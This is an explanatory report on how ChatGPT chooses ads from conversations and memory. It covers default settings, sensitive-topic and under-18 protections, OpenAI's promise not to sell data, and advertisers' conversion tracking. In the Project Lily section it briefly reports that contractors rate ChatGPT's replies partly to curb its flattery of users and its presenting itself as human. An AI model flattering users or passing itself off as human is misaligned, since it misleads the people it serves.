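A user can also turn off memory entirely. Search Engine Roundtable quotes a user who had done so and found the ad switch for past chats and memory grayed out. Turning memory off seems to stop ChatGPT from using it to choose ads, but it also stops ChatGPT from using it to give better answers.

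Keeping ad clicks out of ChatGPT's memory fits OpenAI's promise that ads don't influence answers. If ChatGPT's memory included a user's click on a Toyota ad, it might favor Toyotas the next time the user asked about cars, and the ad would then have influenced the answer.

ChatGPT can still recall a conversation that the user started with "Ask ChatGPT", because the user chose to share that ad with it. If personalization is on, the conversation could also help choose later ads. The "Delete ads data" option wouldn't remove the conversation, because it doesn't affect chats.

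### The dispute over the default

Many of the chats in people's accounts date from before ChatGPT had ads. The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* quotes Zoë Hitzig, who resigned from OpenAI over advertising, calling them "an archive of human candor that has no precedent". People had told ChatGPT about medical fears, relationship problems and religious beliefs, and those who did so before 2026 had little reason to think about advertisers. OpenAI says past chats and memory can be used to choose ads "starting in February 2026", which is when the practice began. The help page has no rule that excludes older chats.

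Critics also say that most people never change a setting. CIPPIC, a Canadian law clinic that works on technology policy, rewrote OpenAI's principles as a cynic might read them. In its version of "choice and control", OpenAI gives users settings but relies on the default and on dark patterns, designs that steer people towards the choice a company prefers.

In defense of personalization, OpenAI said in January that it wanted people to see "truly relevant, high-quality ads" and to be able to turn personalization off. Free and Go users will usually see ads with or without personalization, and a new parent looking for a car may well prefer an ad for a child seat to one for a sports car. Anyone who dislikes personalization can turn it off without losing messages or paying.

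This is a good argument for offering personalized ads but a weaker one for turning them on by default, because OpenAI could ask people first. It has promised to do so in Europe, where users will have to opt in to personalized ads, according to Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*. Digiday's *OpenAI builds offerings on consent as it expands ChatGPT ads to Europe* said European data protection law had mostly forced the company to ask for consent.

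Research on web tracking suggests that nearly everyone keeps the default setting. Johnson, Shriver and Du (2020), in *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising*, studied a program that let Americans opt out of behavioural advertising by clicking an icon on an ad. Only 0.23 per cent of the ad views in their data came from people who had opted out. Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, tested cookie notices on more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. They concluded that if websites asked about each purpose separately and left every box unticked, fewer than 0.1 per cent of visitors would agree to third-party cookies.

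The two studies covered different countries and different notices, but almost nobody refused tracking when it was on by default or accepted it when it was off. Most people seem to have kept the default, so it is hard to read both results as what people really want.

Small obstacles to opting out also matter. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens et al., 2020) reports an experiment with 40 people in which removing the opt-out button from the first page of a consent notice raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. OpenAI's switch is in a settings menu, which a user may never open.

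These figures concern cookies, and people may care more about their chats. OpenAI presumably knows how many users have turned personalization off, but it hasn't published the number. In March it reported that users rarely dismissed ads, but someone can tolerate an ad without knowing that OpenAI chose it partly based on an old chat.

OpenAI also has a financial reason to prefer the current default. Johnson and colleagues found that ads shown to people who had opted out earned 52 per cent less than comparable ads shown to people who hadn't. The difference is probably smaller in ChatGPT, where the current chat alone can reveal a lot about what someone wants to buy.

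OpenAI made a similar choice with a separate setting for marketing cookies, which it uses to promote its own products on sites such as Instagram. In an email dated 30 April, it said it was sharing limited data, such as cookie IDs and email addresses, with advertising partners, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now tracks users for ads by default*. OpenAI said the data did not include chats. WIRED found the setting already on in two free accounts, a small sample, but not for paying users. The setting is under "Data Controls", so someone who has turned off everything in "Ads controls" may still have it on.

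### How Meta uses chats with Meta AI

Meta uses conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI, to choose ads on Facebook and Instagram, according to Zoltan. It shows no ads in the conversations themselves. It uses both typed and spoken chats, except those on topics it lists as sensitive. Someone who tells Meta AI about a new baby could see ads for strollers on Instagram.

Zoltan found no opt-out setting. Users can avoid Meta AI, or keep WhatsApp out of Accounts Center, the tool that links a person's Meta accounts. Meta doesn't use the chats this way in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea.

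ChatGPT users have more control. They can keep past chats out of their ads without paying, and they can open a menu on each ad to learn why they are seeing it. The connection between chats and ads is also easier to notice than on Instagram, because both appear in the same app. But for people who never open the settings, both companies' defaults allow a conversation from last month to influence the ads they see today.

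Microsoft's approach with Copilot is closer to OpenAI's. Copilot shows ads to signed-in users without a Microsoft 365 subscription, and its personalized ads can use chat history, memories and other data Microsoft holds about the user. As in ChatGPT, users can turn off ad personalization.

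## Keeping ads away from health, politics and minors

OpenAI keeps ads out of some conversations regardless of the user's settings. It says on its help page that ads can't appear near sensitive topics, "including personal health, mental health, or politics". It accepts no political advertising. It also shows no ads to users it identifies as under 18, based on the age on the account and, where available, a prediction of the user's age.

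### What the rule covers now

The rule was broader in February, when OpenAI's launch post excluded ads from "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics", without the word "personal". In April, OpenAI stopped blocking ads by default in conversations about medical, legal and financial advice, according to the changelog in its *Ad policies* (2026). An ad may now appear with a general question about how statins work, but should not appear with a user's account of their own heart disease. The launch post kept its old wording, as Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* pointed out.

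In the November version of the policy, the protected situations include significant mental distress in a specific person and a sensitive health condition in the user, a relative or a close friend. OpenAI also lists grief, loneliness, relationship distress, unstable housing, urgent legal trouble, serious financial hardship and unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT.

The policy rules out ads near political advocacy, persuasion or campaigning, and near conversations that focus on contentious social issues. A request to explain how the US Senate works fits neither category, so an ad could apparently appear near it, although the help page simply lists "politics".

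OpenAI has separate rules on who may buy ads:

| Field | What OpenAI may accept in the United States | What it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Health insurance, hospitals, dental and vision services, medical tests, supplements | Experimental therapies, unsupported treatment claims, products that prey on distress |
| Finance | Credit cards, mortgages, personal loans, investing services | Debt settlement, credit repair |
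| Law | Licensed lawyers, since August | Unlicensed legal services |
| Politics | Nothing | Ads about elections, public policy or contested social issues, and all government ads |

OpenAI must approve health and finance advertisers case by case. Outside the United States, it generally refuses ads for medicine and legal services, and it refuses financial ads unless it has approved them. A US hospital can advertise in ChatGPT if OpenAI approves it, but its ad shouldn't appear under a user's description of their own chest pain.

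### Deciding which conversations are sensitive

OpenAI's staff couldn't read every conversation that might carry an ad, so software has to judge which ones are too sensitive. OpenAI says its safeguards take into account the subject, whether it is central to the discussion, and whether someone has disclosed a sensitive personal situation. An ad may still appear after a passing reference to a sensitive subject, and may be blocked even when the subject is presented as fiction or education.

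OpenAI says it uses language models and classifiers (programs that sort items into categories) to review ads and the pages they link to. It doesn't describe the software that sorts conversations or publish the software's error rate.

In January, before the first ad ran, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights asked how a model could reliably recognize a sensitive topic among the billions of personal questions that people submit every day. The task is difficult because there are so many chats and because OpenAI protects "sensitive" health conditions without saying which ones count. A user might write, "My mother can't manage the stairs any more. Which stairlift should we get?" This is a shopping question for which an ad might be useful, but it also discloses a relative's health problem. Two careful people could disagree about whether the chat is sensitive, and software trained on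 their judgments would reproduce that inconsistency.

Other cases, such as a user in a suicidal crisis, are much clearer, so a classifier can be valuable even if it is unreliable on stairlifts. But the April change made classification harder, because blocking every medical conversation only required recognizing the subject. Now the software must also determine whether a particular person is ill, which users often don't say. Someone who asks about the side effects of a chemotherapy drug could be a student or a patient.

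### What a small error rate would mean

The following numbers are invented. Suppose people have 1 billion chats a day on the plans with ads, and 2 per cent, or 20 million, are sensitive. If the software misses 1 per cent of those, it treats 200,000 sensitive chats as harmless. If a quarter of the chats that pass the check show an ad, 50,000 ads a day appear where they shouldn't, or about 18 million a year.

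OpenAI could make the software stricter, but it would then usually block more harmless chats as well:

| Invented setting | Sensitive chats missed | Misplaced ads a day | Harmless chats blocked | Ordinary ads lost a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 1% | 50,000 | 1% | 2.45 million |
| Stricter | 0.1% | 5,000 | 5% | 12.25 million |

In this example, the stricter setting prevents 45,000 misplaced ads a day but also blocks 9.8 million ordinary ones. The company that chooses the setting is also the one that loses the revenue. Microsoft faced a similar choice with Copilot and gave unwanted ads a heavier penalty.

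OpenAI acknowledges in its ad policies that "no review system is perfect" and says it uses monitoring and user reports to find ads that break its rules. It hasn't published how many of these ads it finds.

### The search for misplaced ads

No academic study seems to have tested the rule by starting sensitive conversations in ChatGPT and counting the ads. The closest evidence comes from marketing companies that were studying other questions.

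SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* covers 50,006 commercial prompts in 20 categories, collected in the United States on 23 July. ChatGPT showed an ad for 12,974 of them (25.94 per cent), and the rate for healthcare was slightly higher, at 28.69 per cent. That doesn't establish that OpenAI broke its rules on health ads, as Search Engine Journal explained, because the prompts were commercial queries about healthcare, not personal health conversations, and SE Ranking didn't publish the list. SE Ranking sells software that tracks ads in ChatGPT.

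SE Ranking's 28.76 per cent figure for news and politics is similarly ambiguous. Many of those prompts were about newspaper and newsletter subscriptions, and the leading advertiser was a direct mail company. More than half of the ads in the category matched their own prompt no better than a random one, which suggests the ad system didn't choose them for political relevance.

Steady Demand, a marketing agency, found that lawyers' ads in ChatGPT usually matched the specific issue in the query, such as divorce or custody. OpenAI allows licensed lawyers to advertise, and their ads may be acceptable beside a simple request for a custody lawyer. But people looking for a custody lawyer are often in the kind of distress that OpenAI lists as off limits for ads, so whether they see one may depend on how much they tell ChatGPT about their situation.

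A direct test would need many chats. With the looser setting in the invented example, one sensitive chat in 400 would carry an ad. A researcher who tried 100 such chats would have a 78 per cent chance of seeing no ads, and would need about 1,200 for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. A user's screenshot could prove that a misplaced ad had appeared, but not how often this happens.

### Can an old health chat influence a later ad?

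Keeping ads out of a health conversation doesn't prevent OpenAI from using that conversation to choose ads elsewhere. For example, a user with ads personalization on might discuss their diabetes in March and see no ads. If they ask for road trip snacks in a new chat in April, the March chat might help bring up an ad for sugar-free snacks.

OpenAI doesn't appear to answer this question in its published rules. Several of them come close:

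- On its help page, OpenAI says past chats and memory can inform ads when personalization is on. It makes no exception there for health. It does promise that advertisers never receive sensitive information, but OpenAI can use a chat to choose an ad without showing it to the advertiser.
- The placement rules in the ad policies concern the conversation where the ad would appear. They don't mention earlier ones.
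- In its US privacy policy, OpenAI says, "We don't process sensitive data for the purpose of inferring characteristics about you." This might rule out labeling the user as diabetic in order to choose ads. It might not rule out matching the text of an old chat to an ad, and OpenAI doesn't explain the phrase.
- In OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), the company says it doesn't target ads using data synced from connected health accounts, such as medical records or Apple Health. Conversations that draw on those accounts can still create memories, and the notice doesn't address whether such memories can inform ads.

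OpenAI also briefly removed a sentence about sensitive data from its privacy policy during an earlier revision, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Enables Marketing Cookies by Default for Free ChatGPT Users*. OpenAI called the removal an error and put a similar sentence back.

OpenAI's rules explicitly exclude synced medical records but apparently not what people type, which includes a great deal about their health. OpenAI may filter out old health chats without saying so, but nothing in the rules clearly forbids the snack ad. Users who want to be sure have to turn off past chats and memory for ads, or have the conversation in a Temporary Chat without personalization.

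The rules on who may advertise offer some protection here, because they apply wherever the ad appears. In *Queering the Audits* (2026), four workshop participants worried that a hypothetical chatbot that uses intimate disclosures to choose ads might show casino promotions to people with gambling problems and predatory financial products to people in debt. OpenAI bans ads for gambling and debt settlement, but it allows approved lenders to advertise personal loans in the United States. A user who described serious debts last month might therefore see a loan ad in a chat about holidays.

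### What users fear about health ads

For *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI*, Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 Americans who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. All were assigned female at birth, and four were non-binary. Half lived in states that ban abortion. Eleven used ChatGPT more than any other chatbot for these questions. The video interviews lasted 60 to 90 minutes.

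Twelve participants worried about companies selling their data, which they feared would lead to intrusive health ads. One said that someone who asked about pain in their "private area" might be offended by an ad for an STD test. Another called ads connected to their conversations "weird, creepy".

OpenAI's placement rule should prevent the first of these ads from appearing in the conversation about the pain. But the participants' fear extended beyond that conversation, because an ad shown a week later could be just as unwelcome. They also connected such ads with the sale of data, although OpenAI can show a matching ad without selling any data.

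Even so, 15 of the 18 felt comfortable or neutral about asking chatbots about reproductive health in general. Many became more cautious about abortion, mainly because they feared prosecution, not ads. Fifteen also held back some information. One wanted to ask Copilot about miscarriage but decided against it. The researchers chose a small, varied group to explore people's reasoning, so these counts don't measure how common each fear is among the public. The paper appeared in April 2026, and the interviews probably took place before ChatGPT had ads.

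### A comparison with Apple's App Store

Apple's App Store shows what can happen without a placement rule like OpenAI's. In *Poor Privacy Practices Of The Apple App Store*, Leith (2026) recorded the data sent between an iPhone 8 in Ireland and Apple's servers. The test user searched for apps on sensitive subjects, and the first result was almost always an ad. A search for "skin cancer app" brought up an ad for a mole-checking app, and "diabetes app" brought up one for an app called Dosie. The user had turned off personalized ads before both searches. Before turning them off, the user had also searched for "gay dating apps" and got an ad for the dating app Hinge.

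Leith found no way to stop Apple from using a user's search terms to choose ads. Similarly, OpenAI still uses the current conversation to choose ads when a user turns off personalization in ChatGPT. Unlike Apple, OpenAI promises to show no ads if that conversation is about the user's own health.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Apple. A person who types "diabetes app" is looking for a product and has disclosed less than someone who describes their symptoms to a chatbot. OpenAI's current rules might allow an ad on a bare request for a diabetes app too. The main experiments also used one phone and a few searches, so they can show that Apple's system matched ads to sensitive searches, but not how often this happens across the App Store.

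### Predicting who is under 18

Teenagers can give a false date of birth, so OpenAI also estimates users' ages. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (January 2026) lists these signals: the user's stated age, the account's age, the times of day the user is active, and patterns of use over time. The company's current help pages add the general topics a user discusses. A new account used mostly for algebra homework and rarely during school hours would presumably look like a teenager's, but a math teacher's account might too. OpenAI hasn't published how much each signal counts.

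If the model predicts that a user may be under 18, OpenAI moves an eligible account to a version of ChatGPT with extra protections and no ads. OpenAI says it also chooses this safer version when it is unsure. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adults can correct a mistake by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company. OpenAI then stops predicting their age.

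TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that some adults had ended up in the teenage version, which has no ads but restricts what they can do. Mistaking minors for adults matters more for the promise about minors. Sherwood News cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that the age-detection system had made this error with minors about 12 per cent of the time. The Decoder, covering the same report in March, put the number of users under 18 at about 100 million a week.

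Together, those figures imply that the system could mistake about 12 million minors for adults. The number who see ads should be lower, because some have told OpenAI their real age, use ad-free plans, or live in countries where ChatGPT doesn't show ads. OpenAI may also have improved the system since March, but it hasn't published a current error rate.

OpenAI's promise to keep ads away from minors applies only to accounts, so a 14-year-old who uses ChatGPT without signing in can still see ads, though only those suitable for all audiences. In the first week of the ad test, an OpenAI spokesperson said the next round would include logged-out users, according to AdExchanger's *I Asked ChatGPT Where My Ads Were*.

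## The promise not to sell conversations

OpenAI made its main privacy promise about ads in January 2026, before the first ad ran. It promised to keep users' conversations "private from advertisers" and to "never sell your data to advertisers". On its help page, OpenAI adds that advertisers have no access to chats, chat history, memories or personal details. These promises cover only what advertisers receive and don't limit what OpenAI itself does with the conversations.

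### What each clause covers

"Private from advertisers" means that companies buying ads can't read what people write to ChatGPT. The grocer whose enchilada kit appears in the potluck chat, for example, doesn't see the chat. OpenAI can still analyze the chat to choose the ad, and the clause covers only advertisers. In its US privacy policy, OpenAI reserves the right to disclose personal data to vendors, affiliates, any company that takes over its business, and government authorities. It may share data with authorities when the law requires it or when it decides "in our sole discretion" that someone has broken the law or its own terms. The promise about advertisers therefore doesn't help people who fear prosecution over abortion, as many in Kaleva and colleagues' study did.

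OpenAI's promise to "never sell your data to advertisers" rules out selling a car maker a list of users who have asked about family cars, but it allows OpenAI to charge the car maker for showing those users an ad. The help page's summary of OpenAI's principles makes a broader promise to "never sell user data". Because it doesn't mention advertisers, this version would also rule out selling to an insurer or a data broker (a company that trades in personal information).

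The promise is most specific about personal details. OpenAI says advertisers never receive a user's name, email address, precise location, IP address, or sensitive information about health or politics. Advertisers get totals, such as the number of clicks.

An advertiser can still infer what a user discussed with ChatGPT when the user clicks its ad. For example, a law firm could write context hints for people considering divorce and link its ad to a page it uses for nothing else. Anyone who arrives on that page has probably been discussing divorce with ChatGPT. The firm also sees the visitor's IP address, as any website does, and learns their name if they fill in the contact form. OpenAI has still kept its promise, because it didn't send the firm any of this information.

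OpenAI tries to limit such inferences by contract. Its *Advertising Terms* (2026) prohibit advertisers from combining their reports with other data in a way that identifies a person, selling the reports, or using them to build profiles of OpenAI's users. An advertiser that misuses reports could be liable for lost profits and other indirect damages, which the terms generally exclude in other cases. Enforcement is up to OpenAI, which can't easily see what advertisers do on their own servers. The contract gives third parties no rights, so users would have trouble enforcing it themselves.

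An ad can also reflect a conversation the advertiser has never seen. OpenAI's *Ad Tools Terms* (2026) allow its AI tools to tailor an ad to "the context of a user's interaction". They also forbid advertisers to set up the tools so that an ad reveals private information about a user or implies access to it. It may be hard to tailor an ad this way without breaking that rule. If the potluck host has told ChatGPT that they don't have an oven, an ad that begins "No oven needed" is helpful, but it also looks as though the grocer has read the chat.

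### Using data without handing it over

OpenAI's promise depends on the difference between giving advertisers data and using the data in-house to sell them access to people. Suppose a user tells ChatGPT that they hate their job and want to leave. If OpenAI sold that information, a recruiter or the user's employer could buy it. If OpenAI uses it in-house, the recruiter pays for an ad under ChatGPT's answer and learns who the user is only if the user gets in touch, while the employer learns nothing.

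The promise not to sell conversations protects users because a company that buys a copy of someone's data can keep it, resell it or lose it in a breach, and deleting the original chat won't delete the copy. If the data stays with OpenAI, the user has only one company and one set of controls to deal with. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to keep the promise, since an advertiser with its own copy could use it to find the same people on other sites and would have less reason to keep buying ads in ChatGPT.

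The case against the distinction is that many people object to the use of their words, whoever holds them. The user who hates their job wanted advice, and OpenAI charged a recruiter to reach them because of what they had confided. It may be little comfort that the recruiter never saw the text, because the recruiter didn't need it once OpenAI had used it to choose who saw the ad and when.

*How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts* (Cox, 2026), an article on the technology news site 404 Media, quotes Zach Edwards, a co-founder of DecryptAds, which collects data about online ads for research. Edwards said OpenAI was "boiling the frog," like most other large companies that start to make money from their audiences, and hoping users wouldn't notice what the ads meant for their privacy.

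Users think of their chats as private. Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users, and 82 per cent rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, a higher share than for email or social media posts. Even so, nearly half had discussed their health with a chatbot, and over a third had discussed their finances. Selling chats would therefore be serious, but these figures don't show whether people mind OpenAI using their chats itself as much.

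The no-sale promise does nothing for people who do mind it. They have to rely on the ad settings or avoid ads altogether.

### "Sell" and "share" in California law

OpenAI's US privacy policy puts "sell" in quotation marks because state privacy laws give the word a special meaning. The definition in the California Consumer Privacy Act is broad. As quoted in IAPP's *What does valuable consideration mean under the CCPA*, an early article from an association of privacy professionals, it covers renting out, disclosing or otherwise making personal information available to another company "for monetary or other valuable consideration". A company that swaps customer data for a useful service might therefore be selling it, even if nobody pays.

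"Share" has a narrower meaning in California law than in everyday English. It means giving personal information to a third party, whether or not anyone pays for it, for cross-context behavioral advertising, which is advertising based on what people do on other companies' websites and apps.

Choosing an ad from someone's chats doesn't seem to count as selling or sharing them, because OpenAI collects the chats, picks the ad and shows it within its own service, without sending the chats to a third party. OpenAI could use years of old chats to choose ads and still truthfully say that it hadn't sold or shared them.

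In a draft rule, the California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) used a wider category, "behavioral advertising", which included cross-context advertising. The draft exempted non-personalized ads as long as the company didn't also use the information to build a profile. It would probably have covered ads chosen from last month's chats but not ads based only on the current chat.

OpenAI does "share" data, as California law defines the word, when it uses marketing cookies to advertise its own products elsewhere. OpenAI says it gives social networks and large advertising platforms data that includes cookie IDs, IP addresses, hashed email addresses and phone numbers, and basic facts such as whether someone has signed up for the Free plan. Here OpenAI is the advertiser, and the data helps another company show a Free user an ad for ChatGPT Pro. Users can opt out in the settings or by turning on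 Global Privacy Control, a signal that some browsers can send to every website.

OpenAI classes this as sharing, but it could arguably be called a sale. OpenAI presumably gets more effective ads in return for the data, and a court might consider that "valuable consideration". California also has a rule against getting around the definitions. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2025), it applies to contracts that purposely leave out any payment although one side gets "something of value or use". The label makes little practical difference to Californians, who can opt out of both selling and sharing, but it matters to OpenAI because the company has said publicly that it doesn't sell data.

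### Does the privacy policy match the promise?

Infinity Compliance's *OpenAI's Privacy Policy and Ads Principles seem at odds*, a reposted press article from early 2026, compared the January principles with OpenAI's June 2025 privacy policy, which said OpenAI did not process personal data for "targeted advertising" purposes. The article argued that an advertising business would be "untenable" if OpenAI followed that policy to the letter.

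OpenAI's policy never ruled out ads based on ChatGPT conversations, because it gave "targeted advertising" its meaning in state privacy laws. Those laws generally define the term as ads based on people's activity on other companies' sites. The writer's reading was still natural, and few users would have known the legal definition.

The article also contrasts OpenAI's promise to keep conversations private with its collection of everything users type. The two are consistent if "private" means only "private from advertisers". The writer correctly suspected that OpenAI would base its ads on this data.

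OpenAI changed the policy on 30 April. WIRED printed the old and new wording side by side. OpenAI kept the statement that it doesn't "sell" personal data, but removed the statements that it didn't share data for cross-context advertising or process it for targeted advertising. The old wording apparently stayed in place for the first 11 weeks of ads in ChatGPT.

Reports differed on whether the April change broke the January promise. EMARKETER's *OpenAI expands user data sharing as ChatGPT ad ambitions grow* called the change a departure from "never sell" but acknowledged that the new policy didn't authorize sales. PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data* (2026) concluded that the promises remained "intact in letter".

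PPC Land's conclusion fits the text better. OpenAI gives its marketing partners identifiers, not conversations, so that they can show ads for OpenAI. But EMARKETER was right that the new policy lets OpenAI share more user data than the old one did. Advertisers may now also tell OpenAI what its users have bought.

The policy and the promise now broadly agree, but they leave one gap. OpenAI says it may remove identifying details from personal data and share the result with third parties. It commits not to re-identify data that it holds in this form, but it doesn't say whether chats with the names removed would still be "your data" under the no-sale promise. Removing names also doesn't always make chats anonymous, because people often describe their jobs, families and towns in enough detail to identify themselves.

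### The contractors who read chats

OpenAI has this difficulty when it lets people review chats. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real users' prompts and sometimes whole conversations. The report drew on leaked internal documents and on prompts that 404 Media had seen. The contractors rate and criticize ChatGPT's replies, partly to make it flatter users less and stop it from presenting itself as human.

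OpenAI responded that it tries to remove personal information before the chats reach reviewers, who don't see usernames. It acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably don't imagine "some contractor somewhere" analyzing their conversations. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models.

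Project Lily doesn't break the promise about ads, because the contractors aren't advertisers and their job, as Cox describes it, is to improve ChatGPT's answers. But that promise is only that conversations stay private from advertisers. If someone tells ChatGPT about an affair, a contractor might still read about it.

Turning off ads personalization wouldn't prevent this, because a separate setting controls whether OpenAI can train on a user's chats. Users can opt out of training there or use Temporary Chats, which OpenAI says don't go toward improving its models. Either choice should keep a chat out of a project like this one, although OpenAI also monitors content for fraud and misuse.

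In October, 404 Media advertised its findings in ChatGPT. It bought two ads that began "ChatGPT isn't private. OpenAI hires humans to read users' chats", with context hints describing people who ask about privacy. OpenAI ran the ads, so its review process evidently doesn't block all criticism of the company. The experiment also shows how in-house targeting works. 404 Media could aim ads at people worried about the privacy of their chats without seeing those chats.

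### How binding the promise is

The no-sale promise is a company policy, which gives it some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against companies that mislead the public, and California can enforce its own rules on selling and sharing personal data. Secretly selling chats to an advertiser would clearly be deceptive. A case against OpenAI for targeting ads in-house would be much weaker, because the company has disclosed that it does this.

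No FTC case, state enforcement action or court ruling appears to have tested the promise. This is only weak evidence that OpenAI has kept it, because a breach would be hard to detect. If OpenAI sent chats directly from its servers to a buyer, nothing unusual would show up on the user's phone, and recordings like Buchodi's would not capture the transfer. Proof would probably have to come from internal records, a whistleblower or the buyer.

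OpenAI can also change the promise. In January it said that its commitment to putting users first "won't change", but it set no procedure for revising the individual principles. Zoë Hitzig, the researcher who resigned over ads, expects commercial pressure to weaken them. OpenAI says in its privacy policy that it may update the policy and will post the new version with its date, unless the law requires another kind of notice. Its contract with advertisers, by contrast, entitles them to at least 30 days' notice of most changes that materially affect them.

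If OpenAI weakened this promise, the change could also affect conversations people have already had. OpenAI didn't exempt older chats when it began using past chats for ads in February, and it could do the same again. Users who don't want to depend on the promise can delete their old chats. OpenAI says it removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, unless it needs them for legal or safety reasons or has already separated them from the user's account for training.

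## What advertisers learn and what they send back

When OpenAI began testing ads in February, it said advertisers would receive only aggregate reports, with totals such as how many times people had viewed or clicked an ad. A grocer, for example, would learn that 900 people clicked its ad, but not who they were. OpenAI still describes its reports this way, but advertisers now also send it data about what people do on other websites.

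### From counting clicks to counting sales

Clicks alone don't show whether an ad paid for itself. Advertisers care more about conversions, the actions they want people to take after a click, such as buying something or signing up. These happen on the advertiser's website, so OpenAI doesn't know about them unless the advertiser reports them.

In May, OpenAI announced two tools for this. Its pixel is code that advertisers add to their web pages to report visitors' actions to OpenAI from the visitors' browsers. The Conversions API lets an advertiser's server send OpenAI the same kind of report. OpenAI said the tools would give advertisers "aggregated performance insights".

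Advertisers could soon use these reports both to count sales and to decide where their ads appeared. Campaigns optimized for conversions started on 5 June, according to Relevant Audience's *ChatGPT Ads adds view-through conversions on a fixed one-day window*. Suppose the ad for the enchilada kit gets 100 clicks from people on a tight budget and 100 from people short of time. The first group buys two kits and the second buys eight. Software that counts only clicks would treat the two kinds of conversation alike, but software that also receives sales reports can learn to favor the second. By the end of August, most campaigns used either pay-per-click or bidding for outcomes, and OpenAI called the pixel and the Conversions API "important foundations for measurement and optimization".

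In August, OpenAI also started reporting view-through conversions, which happen within a day of someone seeing an ad without clicking it. Advertisers found out from changes to the documentation, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT Ads gains view-through conversions with a fixed 1-day window*. OpenAI keeps these conversions separate from the main total and doesn't use them for bidding or billing.

Advertisers also wanted outsiders to check OpenAI's numbers, because a company that sells ads benefits when they look effective. In May, OpenAI's head of ads, Asad Awan, promised third-party measurement but had no partners or exact timeline, according to Digiday's *OpenAI opens up ChatGPT ads manager to the U.S*. The data company LiveRamp connected its service to ChatGPT's ads on 10 June, PPC Land's *ChatGPT advertisers face 10 days to opt out of automatic advanced matching* reported. AppsFlyer and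 Adjust, which measure app installs, followed in July. By the end of August, OpenAI had more than 50 technology and measurement partners.

Not all of these partners check OpenAI's numbers. OpenAI's *Set up Measurement Partner Integrations* lists incrementality measurement, which estimates how many sales would have happened without the ad, but also "sharing conversion events with ChatGPT Ads". A partner that only shares conversion events sends OpenAI more data without checking its numbers.

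### One purchase, step by step

Suppose the potluck host clicks the ad for the enchilada kit and buys one for $25.99. If the grocer uses both the pixel and the Conversions API, the sale works like this:

1. **The ad appears.** OpenAI has the potluck chat, the user's account and a record that it showed the ad. The grocer has nothing about this person.
2. **The user clicks.** OpenAI records the click and adds a code called oppref to the end of the address of the grocer's page.
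3. **The page loads.** The grocer's server receives the code and, as with any visit, the user's IP address and browser type. The pixel saves the code in a cookie on the grocer's site for 30 days. It also saves a random reference for the browser, which lasts a year.
4. **The user pays.** The grocer now has the user's name, delivery address and order. The pixel can send OpenAI the item, price, time of purchase and click code, usually along with some details about the customer. The grocer's server can report the same sale, with an ID that stops OpenAI from counting it twice.
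5. **OpenAI links the sale to the click.** It looks for an eligible click within the campaign's time limit. It can then connect the order to the click and, through its own records, to the account and the chat.
6. **The grocer checks its report.** Its total for the campaign has gone up by one.

The report doesn't include the customer's name or quote the chat, so it is consistent with the February promise. But the grocer can tell without the report that this customer came from ChatGPT, because the click code was in the web address. OpenAI has also learned about a purchase on a site it doesn't own.

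A total can also describe a single person. If an ad has one click and one sale, the grocer can find the only matching order in its own records. OpenAI doesn't mention a minimum group size in its documentation for the pixel or the Conversions API.

OpenAI's *Conversion Measurement* says the company may use patterns in known conversions to estimate how many other sales came from ads, so the reported total may include sales that OpenAI hasn't linked to any particular click.

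### Which details OpenAI receives

The click code can get lost, for example when someone clicks on a phone and buys on a laptop. OpenAI therefore invites advertisers to send other details that might identify the customer. Two developer guides, OpenAI's *Measurement Pixel* and OpenAI's *Conversions API*, list them:

| Detail | How it reaches OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Email address, phone number, first and last name, customer number | Hashed |
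| Country, region, city, postal code | Unhashed |
| IP address and browser type | Unhashed |
| Android advertising ID, a code that identifies a phone to advertisers | Unhashed, through the Conversions API only |
| Product, quantity, price and time | Unhashed |

The details that identify the customer are optional. Hashing turns text into a code, in this case 64 characters long. The same email address always produces the same code, but nobody can simply run the calculation backwards to get the address.

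Hashing doesn't hide a customer from a company that already has their email address. OpenAI can hash the addresses of its own account holders and look for matching codes in the advertiser's data. KIberblick's *KI-Chats geben Gesprächsdaten an Tracker weiter* (2026), an article from a German site about AI, makes this point about advertising platforms in general. Hashing protects phone numbers even less, because there are only ten billion possible ten-digit numbers and a computer can try them all.

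OpenAI also recommends that advertisers send it every conversion, including those without a click code, because it needs the full set to find and count sales to people who saw an ad but didn't click. If the grocer follows this advice, it will report customers who never saw its ad, including some who have never used ChatGPT.

### Automatic advanced matching

At first, advertisers had to choose which customer details to send. With automatic advanced matching (AAM), the pixel looks for those details automatically. OpenAI made AAM the default for new pixels and announced that it would turn AAM on for existing ones on 17 August 2026.

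Advertisers could opt out of the AAM change before the deadline and can still turn AAM off, although TechWyse's *OpenAI Adds oCPC Bidding, Product Carousels, and Mandatory AAM Deadline to ChatGPT* called the change mandatory. OpenAI's instructions include no equivalent setting for the advertisers' customers.

The best outside evidence on what AAM collects is *ChatGPT now knows what you do on other websites via ad collector* (Buchodi, 2026), which examined several months of traffic from 936 advertisers' pixels. AAM was on for 638 of the 881 pixels whose setting was known (72 per cent), including those of every credit and lending advertiser in the sample.

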